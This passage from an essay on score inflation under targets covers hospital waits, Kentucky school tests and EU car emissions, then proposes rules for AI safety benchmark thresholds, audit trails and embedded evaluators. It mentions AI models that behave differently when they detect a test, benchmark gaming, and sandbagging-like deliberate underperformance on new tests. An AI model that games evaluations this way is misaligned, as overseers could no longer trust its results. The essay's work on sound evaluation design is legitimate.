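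The main weakness of the estimate is its assumption that doctors didn't favour healthier patients when choosing whom to hurry. If they moved healthier patients under four hours and left sicker ones to wait, deaths would look lower in the first group even if speed made no difference. The patients hurried because of the target were similar to the others in age and in how often they had arrived by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small. But doctors can see signs of illness that the records omit, so these checks can't rule out that the hurried patients were healthier.

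The study also estimates the effect of removing the deadline while keeping everything else, including the staff hospitals had already hired to monitor waiting times and the software they had bought to track each patient's wait. The benefit of introducing the target could have been larger or smaller than this estimate.

### School tests with and without consequences

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced its own school test, KIRIS, and used the results to reward and sanction schools. Scores rose fast. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined how much of the rise reflected better learning by comparing KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in each state. NAEP gives no results for individual schools, so a school has nothing to gain by preparing for it.

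Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but did not rise on NAEP. The table gives the gains in mathematics from 1992 to 1996, in standard deviations.

| Grade | Gain on KIRIS | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Eighth | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A gain of 0.61 would move an average fourth-grader to about the 73rd percentile of the 1992 scores, while a gain of 0.17 would move the same student only to about the 57th. If the two tests cover the same mathematics, the difference of 0.44, or about 72% of the fourth-grade gain on KIRIS, is score inflation.

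The two tests did not cover quite the same mathematics, so some of the difference could be real learning that NAEP didn't test. For this to explain the whole difference, the improvement in Kentucky's schools could have helped with only about 28% of what NAEP tested (0.17 divided by 0.61). So little overlap is unlikely, because Kentucky had partly modelled its test on NAEP. Pupils may also have tried less hard on NAEP because it didn't matter to them. That would lower NAEP scores every year, but would distort the gain only if their effort had changed.

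Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky educators for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The educators attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. In a 2008 interview with Education Week, Koretz described Kentucky as one of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research. He also argued that inflation depends on predictability, since teachers can only coach pupils for a test whose content, format or scoring they can foresee.

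The meaning of Kentucky's scores also drifted. In 1997, the state gave some of its fourth-grade tests to fifth-graders instead, and gave seventh-graders some tests that only eighth-graders had taken before. Education Week (1998) cites a report that this change "almost certainly" inflated scores. A comparison with NAEP would show the resulting gap but could not separate it from the effect of coaching.

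Kentucky was an extreme case. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite an earlier comparison of 26 states, in which gains on state tests between 2003 and 2005 exceeded gains on NAEP by 0.08 standard deviations on average. They caution that such gaps can come from differences in curriculum or content as well as from coaching and cheating.

In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and to put low-scoring schools on probation. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that 71 elementary schools were on probation in the first year and that their teachers feared for their jobs. Scores on the test then rose substantially, but the article notes that a change in the city's population, such as the return of middle-class families, could have caused a similar rise.

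Scores on the Iowa test, which had consequences for Chicago's pupils, rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities. The economist Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), also examined an Illinois state test that had no such consequences, and found that the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on it. If better-prepared pupils had moved into the city, scores should have risen on both tests. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from greater effort. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, which did not count.

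These findings changed how specialists judge tests. A chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence of a test's validity gathered when stakes are low is inadequate once they are high. The Lucas critique implies that evidence of an AI benchmark's validity is also inadequate if it was gathered before the benchmark became a threshold.

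### Official and real carbon dioxide emissions

Since 2009, European Union law has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars and fined manufacturers that exceed the limit. The official figures originally came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of gentle acceleration and steady speeds. Manufacturers knew the pattern in advance and could prepare the car for it, for example by choosing tyres with low rolling resistance.

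Drivers' fuel records provide the second measure, since burning a litre of petrol or diesel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide each time. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, used records from more than a million cars and found that real emissions were about 8% above the official figures for cars sold in 2001 and about 39% above them for those sold in 2017.

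Over the same period, the official average emissions of new cars in the EU fell by 30%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 119. Adding the gap to each figure gives real emissions of about 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%, so around two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

Manufacturers could produce this gap without cheating. An engine that switches off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long pauses than on a motorway. The NEDC also left the air conditioning off, while more and more drivers used it. Such differences would have widened the gap even without emission limits, so the ICCT's figures measure inflation and drift together.

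From September 2017 the EU phased in a new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and leaves less room to prepare the car. The same car's measured emissions are usually higher under WLTP. To keep the limits comparable, regulators calculated an NEDC figure for each new car alongside its WLTP figure until 2020, then used each manufacturer's 2020 results to convert its old limit into a new one.

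The conversion gave manufacturers an incentive to do badly on the new test. Suppose a manufacturer's cars averaged 95 grams under the NEDC, exactly its limit, and 115 under the WLTP. Its new limit would be 115. If it raised its WLTP average to 120, the limit would be 120 instead, and it could meet later limits by testing its cars normally again. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some manufacturers were inflating their WLTP results, for instance by starting the test with a flat battery. Soviet factories faced a similar incentive, because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

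The new test narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among cars in Germany with conventional engines, the ICCT estimated the gap at about 8% for those first registered in 2018 and 14% for those from 2022. The EU now requires new cars to carry a meter that records the fuel they use. The Commission's first analysis of these records, published in 2024, covered about 600,000 cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted about 24% more than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. These percentages are higher than the ICCT's, but the two samples differ, and drivers who choose to log their fuel may drive more economically than most.

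Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on petrol, emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. The official calculation assumed that owners would charge them often and drive mostly on electricity, but many did not. The campaign group Transport & Environment used later records from the same meters to estimate a ratio of nearly five for cars registered in 2023. A better laboratory test could not have corrected this, because the error was in an assumption about drivers. The EU has since begun to lower the share of electric driving it assumes.

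On-road measurement can also expose outright cheating. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official test and reduce nitrogen oxide emissions during it. Researchers had uncovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. More laboratory tests would have missed the cheating, and repeated tests have the same limitation for AI models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

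### What separated real gains from inflated ones

England used the same star ratings and threats of dismissal for ambulance times and hospital waiting lists, so the strength of the incentive can't explain why one produced widespread false records and the other mostly real reductions. A better explanation is whether faking an improvement was easier than making one. Changing a recorded response time from eight and a half minutes to just under eight costs nothing, while buying and staffing more ambulances is expensive. In an emergency department with software tracking every patient, the easiest way to meet the target was often to make a decision sooner, which also helped the patient. Kentucky's teachers could raise scores more quickly by practising familiar kinds of question than by improving their pupils' mathematics. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a rule can reward real effort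 only when tricks don't earn the same marks more easily.

It probably also matters how close the measure is to the goal. A long wait is bad for a patient in itself, so a hospital that really shortens it does some good even if it also distorts other decisions. A pupil's answers to 40 test questions, by contrast, matter mainly as evidence of how the pupil would answer the thousands of questions the test left out.

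Neither explanation has been properly tested. There are only a few cases, and researchers could study them only because a second measure existed. Inflation may be worse where there is no second measure. The studies also differ in aim, since Propper and colleagues estimated the effects of a hospital target, whereas Koretz and Barron estimated how far school test scores overstated learning. A test could inflate scores and still improve teaching. Kentucky's small gains on NAEP might be an example, but they are weak evidence that KIRIS helped, because NAEP mathematics scores rose across the country in those years.

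The emergency department study provides the best reason not to sort targets into good and bad. The deadline led doctors to admit people who may not have needed a bed, but the best available estimate is that it also saved lives. A spike just inside a limit shows that people are responding to it, but a separate measure of the outcome is needed to show whether the response helped.

AI benchmarks are more like Kentucky's test than a hospital waiting time, because a score on a few hundred tasks matters mainly as evidence about other tasks. A developer could get evidence more like the hospitals' by tracking something that matters in itself, such as how often users have to undo a coding agent's changes, and having someone with no stake in the result collect the figures.

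## Setting, revising and retiring a benchmark target

Some harms are too serious for a developer to wait and count them once a model is in use, so it has to rely on a benchmark. Suppose a developer promises that its chat model will give usable help with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. An evaluator tests the model on 1,000 such requests, and it gives usable help with 42 of them, or 4.2%. This score is below the limit, but it doesn't show that the developer has kept its promise. Another 1,000 requests would have given a slightly different score, and the 95% interval around this one runs from about 3.0% to 5.4%.

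### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The evaluator can insist that the whole interval lie below the limit. If a model fails on a share p of n items, the upper end of the interval is approximately

p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

On 1,000 items, the upper end of the confidence interval is 4.99% with 38 failures and 5.10% with 39, so the evaluator can allow at most 38 if it must stay below 5%. With an exact calculation, the maximum would be 36. The evaluator should therefore name the method in advance, or someone may choose it after seeing the result.

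This rule protects the public but disadvantages developers. A model with a true failure rate of 4% is within the limit, but it would have 38 or fewer failures in only about 41% of tests. With 10,000 items, a model with an observed rate of 4.2% would pass, because the interval would be 3.8% to 4.6%, but the test would cost ten times as much.

Testing in two stages can reduce the number of items needed. After the first 1,000 items, a model with 38 or fewer failures passes, and one with 66 or more fails because its whole interval is above 5%. For anything in between, such as the model with 42 failures, the evaluator tests another 3,000 items and allows at most 174 failures among all 4,000. A model with a true failure rate of 4% then passes about nine times in ten, and one with a true rate of 5.5% passes less than once in a hundred.

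The same principle works for a trigger threshold. The developer must add safeguards unless the whole interval lies below the threshold. In 2026 Anthropic had such a threshold but no such rule. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set the threshold at the point where AI doubled the speed of the company's progress, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but found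 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR later estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The philosopher Toby Ord puts the speed-up at only 1.4 times, using the same scores, because one model came from a much bigger training run. If his estimate is proportionally as uncertain as METR's, its interval still reaches about 2.1. A rule that required action unless the whole interval was below 2 would therefore have obliged Anthropic to act on either estimate. Rodriguez reports that the company has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the line. Under such a rule, a company will sometimes pay for safeguards before it needs them.

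METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leaders, accounts for uncertainty by having the developer publish two scores. The first is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. A result between the two is a good reason for closer testing. The template also gives reference scores beside each limit left blank for the developer to fill in, such as 79% for human experts on a test of laboratory protocols, so readers can judge how strict the limit is.

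### A complete target statement

The 5% limit means little without the test conditions. A full statement for this example might contain the following terms, with illustrative figures.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To limit how often members of the public can get usable help with serious crimes from the released product |
| Limit | A true failure rate below 5% |
| Decision rule | In 1,000 items, 38 or fewer failures is a pass and 66 or more is a fail. From 39 to 65, the evaluator tests 3,000 more items and allows 174 failures in all 4,000 |
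| Item version | A random draw from version 3 of a private pool of 20,000 requests, with each request used for only one test |
| Failure | Two of three graders, who do not know which model they are grading, judge that an answer gives usable help |
| Scaffold | The product as sold, with its standing instructions, filters and tools. Every mode on sale must pass |
| Test-time compute | Up to 50,000 tokens for each answer |
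| Elicitation | Testers send each request in plain form and in three published rewordings. One harmful answer among the four is a failure |
| Training exclusions | No training on requests from the pool, close copies of them or imitations written by a model |
| Attempts | Two for each model, with both results published |
| Companion limit | The same decision rule for wrongly refusing harmless requests on the same subjects |
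| Events that void a pass | A leak of unused items, faults in more than 2% of items, excluded material in the training data, a new tool in the product, or a doubling of its token allowance |
| Effect of voiding | The limit stays in force, and the developer must pass again within 60 days or withdraw the product |
| Expiry | Eighteen months after adoption, unless an outside audit supports renewal |

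The term on modes would have settled whether xAI's Grok 4 Fast had to meet its honesty limit with reasoning on, off, or both. The companion limit removes the easiest way to pass, which is to make the model refuse everything. The ban on imitations follows from Anthropic's finding that training on test-like dilemmas improved a model's test result but not its results in a broader audit. The ban has a drawback, because ordinary safety training also uses dangerous requests, and people will disagree about which ones count as imitations.

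A small share of faulty items can make a strict limit much stricter. With a 5% limit, a model can fail up to 50 of 1,000 requests. If 20 of those requests are harmless and the graders fail every model for answering them, that leaves room for only 30 real failures, so the limit works like one of about 3%. A developer could then pass most easily by training the model to refuse harmless requests.

Experts broadly support publishing terms like these. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, allow for uncertainty and be open to outside checks, and that companies should disclose breaches. They did not agree on how to justify any particular number. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so it can't show that experts prefer them to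 other kinds of rule.

A developer that fails may use the conditions as an excuse, arguing that the testers used the wrong scaffold or that progress has made the whole test obsolete. The statement limits this by listing the events that matter before anyone knows the result, and by letting them cancel a pass but never a failure. A developer can still dispute whether an event has occurred, so someone else must decide. The list will also miss things, such as a new kind of attack that the three rewordings don't cover, so the evaluator should be able to add events at any time. The developer should not be able to remove any.

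### Private items, fresh items and a second measure

A pool of 20,000 requests provides 20 tests if each stops after a first stage of 1,000 requests, but only five if each needs a second stage, which brings the total to 4,000 per test. If a specialist takes an hour to write and check each request, a two-stage test takes about two years of full-time work. Using new requests for each test keeps developers from learning the items. In the evaluation game described earlier, secrecy also gave the developer a reason to work on abilities that might be tested.

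Refreshed benchmarks take less work to build when they use problems that people write for other reasons. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra discusses, collects programming problems in time-stamped windows, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. He also cites research on two older coding benchmarks, which found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to models' training data. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are easier. Time-stamping has a similar weakness, since a model may score lower on newer problems because they are harder, rather than because the older ones were in its training data.

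Private tests make it harder for the public to check a result. An evaluator can solve much of this problem by publishing the rules, a few sample items and a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file of test items) before the test. When the evaluator later releases the items and grades, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has swapped the items. The evaluator never reuses an item, so releasing it doesn't directly spoil the next test, but it does teach developers what sort of item to expect. Some requests about weapons will be too dangerous to publish. A second evaluator would have to check those, and the public would have to trust both evaluators.

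Keeping test items private helps only if the developer cannot see them either. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted. OpenAI's staff could tune a model towards a test that outsiders could not check.

If a model has only practised one type of item, fresh items of that type won't reveal it. The evaluator needs a second test, written by other people in another style and kept unpublished. Suppose the developer's old model failed on 6% of the main test and 6.5% of the unpublished one, and its new model fails on 3% and 6%. The failure rate has fallen by 3 points on the main test but by only half a point on the unpublished one. This difference of 2.5 points looks like score inflation, but with 1,000 items in each test its margin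 of error is about 2.8 points either way. With 4,000 items in each, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

A second measure that can detect inflation may therefore cost more than the test it checks. It will also become a target if a bad result on it can block a release. It is safer to use a gap between the two results as grounds for an investigation, which might find coaching or a difference in what the tests measure. NAEP could reveal inflated school scores in Kentucky partly because no school had anything to gain from doing well on it.

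### Audit trails

An audit trail is a published record of how testers produced a score and checked the test behind it. Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without one. It would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would also include a separate score for that part. He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks.

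He has buyers in mind as well as researchers. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. These buyers have no time to investigate the tests, but they could notice that a model scores 78% overall and 61% on the clean items.

The trail also has to show the order in which people did things. Suppose reviewers look only at the 42 requests on which the model failed, and strike out 12 as unfair. The model then has 30 failures in 988 requests, or 3.0%, and passes comfortably. Now suppose they review all 1,000 requests without seeing the grades. They strike out 60 as unfair, including the same 12, and regrading the remaining answers turns up 15 harmful ones that the graders had missed. The model then has 45 failures in 940 requests, or 4.8%, and does not pass. Reviewing only the failures favours the developer, because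 it can lower the failure rate but cannot raise it. Blind review of every request avoids this bias, but in this example it means checking 1,000 requests instead of 42.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how to keep a record of revisions when the work involves judgement as well as scores. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 report, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews side by side, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two. Readers can see what METR thought before the company responded. A company that revised its own threshold could likewise publish the old and new wording, along with the model results it had seen before making the change.

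### Linking an old version to a new one

When an evaluator replaces a test, old scores lose their meaning unless someone links the two versions. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old version of a benchmark and 50% on the new one, and its successor scores 60% on the new version. To find the successor's equivalent score on the old version, the evaluator can convert scores to log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are

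ln(p/(1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 80% the ratio is 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. At 50% the ratio is 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. The first model therefore found the new version harder by 1.39. The successor's 60% is a ratio of 1.5 to 1, or 0.41 in log-odds. Adding 1.39 gives 1.79, which is a ratio of 6 to 1, or about 86% on the old version.

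Simply adding the 30-point difference would give 90%, and would turn a score of 80% on the new version into an impossible 110%.

The calculation assumes that every model finds the new version harder by the same amount in log-odds. This is plausible if both versions test the same ability and differ only in difficulty. A second, weaker model can check this. If it scored 50% on the old version, it should score 20% on the new one. If it scores 35% instead, the shift isn't constant. A straight line through the two models' log-odds would then put the successor at about 91%, but two models are too few to show whether the relationship is linear.

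Memorisation that inflated the old scores also inflates the successor's equivalent score. If the first model scored 80% but would have scored only 70% without memorised answers, the successor's equivalent score would be 78% rather than 86%. Sampling error adds further doubt. With 1,000 items in each version, the margin of error around the 86% runs from about 83% to 88%.

Limits can be linked in the same way. Suppose the evaluator writes a harder version of the dangerous-request test, and a reference model that fails on 4% of the old items fails on 8% of the new ones. The old limit of 5% then corresponds to 9.9%. But both rates are based on a few dozen failures, so the equivalent limit could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. With twelve such models, each tested on its own draw of items, the range would narrow to about 9% to 11%. Setting the new limit at the lower end of the range makes it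 unlikely that the new version loosens the limit by accident.

The evaluator should set the new target using models that were on sale before it announced the new version. Otherwise developers could make their models score badly on the new test to get an easier target, as some European carmakers appear to have done with their cars.

### Retirement rules and the timing of changes

In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, a paper on how far companies have adopted AI, Barr (2026) sets a rule in advance for retiring benchmarks. One of the paper's inputs is an index of scores on benchmarks that could become saturated or gamed. When the five leading models average more than 90% on a benchmark, Barr drops it from the index in the next annual cycle. Its replacement must differ from the remaining tests, have the backing of an independent laboratory and correlate with real work. He then calculates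 the old and new versions of the index for 90 days and joins the two series, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

A fixed trigger is useful because nobody can delay retirement to protect a flattering score. But SWE-bench Verified shows how Barr's 90% trigger can fail. In February 2026, Barr listed the benchmark at 80% and described it as approaching the trigger. OpenAI stopped using it the same month. The faulty tasks OpenAI found probably limited a model that had memorised nothing to about 84%, so scores were unlikely to reach 90% without memorisation.

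Joining two series keeps an index smooth, but the index may no longer measure the same thing. Barr's planned successors to SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, are one test of research mathematics and one of abstract reasoning. Either would change what the index measures, and an overlap period could not convert a coding score into a mathematics score.

An annual cycle may also be too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they published an early update to the International AI Safety Report in 2025. In less than a year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. A limit set halfway between those scores would have been well above the best score at one annual review and exceeded well before the next.

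A high pass rate alone doesn't justify retiring an acceptance threshold. If every new model easily meets the 5% limit, the test no longer helps anyone choose between models, but it can still detect one that gets worse. Leaks, faulty items and changes in how people use the product are better reasons to retire it. An expiry date helps address problems that nobody has noticed, but it requires an audit every 18 months even when nothing is wrong.

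Frequent revision gives a developer that expects to miss its limit a chance to loosen it. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company must keep a public changelog with links to earlier versions. A developer could see a bad result, draft a more lenient limit and be within its own rules two weeks later. Because the company publishes a change only when it adopts it, the changelog would reveal this afterwards but not prevent it.

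A better rule lets the evaluator tighten the limit at any time but loosen it only on a scheduled date, and never for a model that the developer has already tested. New models must pass both versions during a 90-day overlap. If the test also changes, the evaluator has to link the old and new tests, because otherwise nobody can tell which limit is stricter. The drawback of this rule is that when a limit really is too strict, a developer may have to wait months for a looser one.

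None of this binds a company that can repeal its own rules, as xAI did when it dropped its numerical limits. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that governments should be able to enforce them. A customer can also write a particular version of a limit into a contract, so that the developer can't change that limit without the customer's consent.

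### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot check several terms in the target statement. Only someone with access to the developer's systems can search the training data for imitations of the test, count the attempts, or confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

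*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It began with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

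OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The most relevant to benchmarks is with Transluce, which will examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that this work lasts only six weeks and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

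Critics consider this much less than OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Access to staff matters for a benchmark target because an employee may know about a failed test that never reached the official records. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from such a conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

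METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows the value of inside access and how redaction limits it. This project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Over about 11 weeks, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No outsider could have established this from published scores. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

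Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That defence is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for a benchmark target, because an evaluator could report the number of failures, the number of attempts and any excluded training data without revealing how the company builds its models.

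The companies also choose their evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a Reuters report that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. METR takes donations and is not paid by the companies, though they give it free access to models. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. An evaluator that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to interpret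 doubtful cases generously. The 5% limit leaves many such cases, including whether an answer gives usable help and whether a training example imitates the test.
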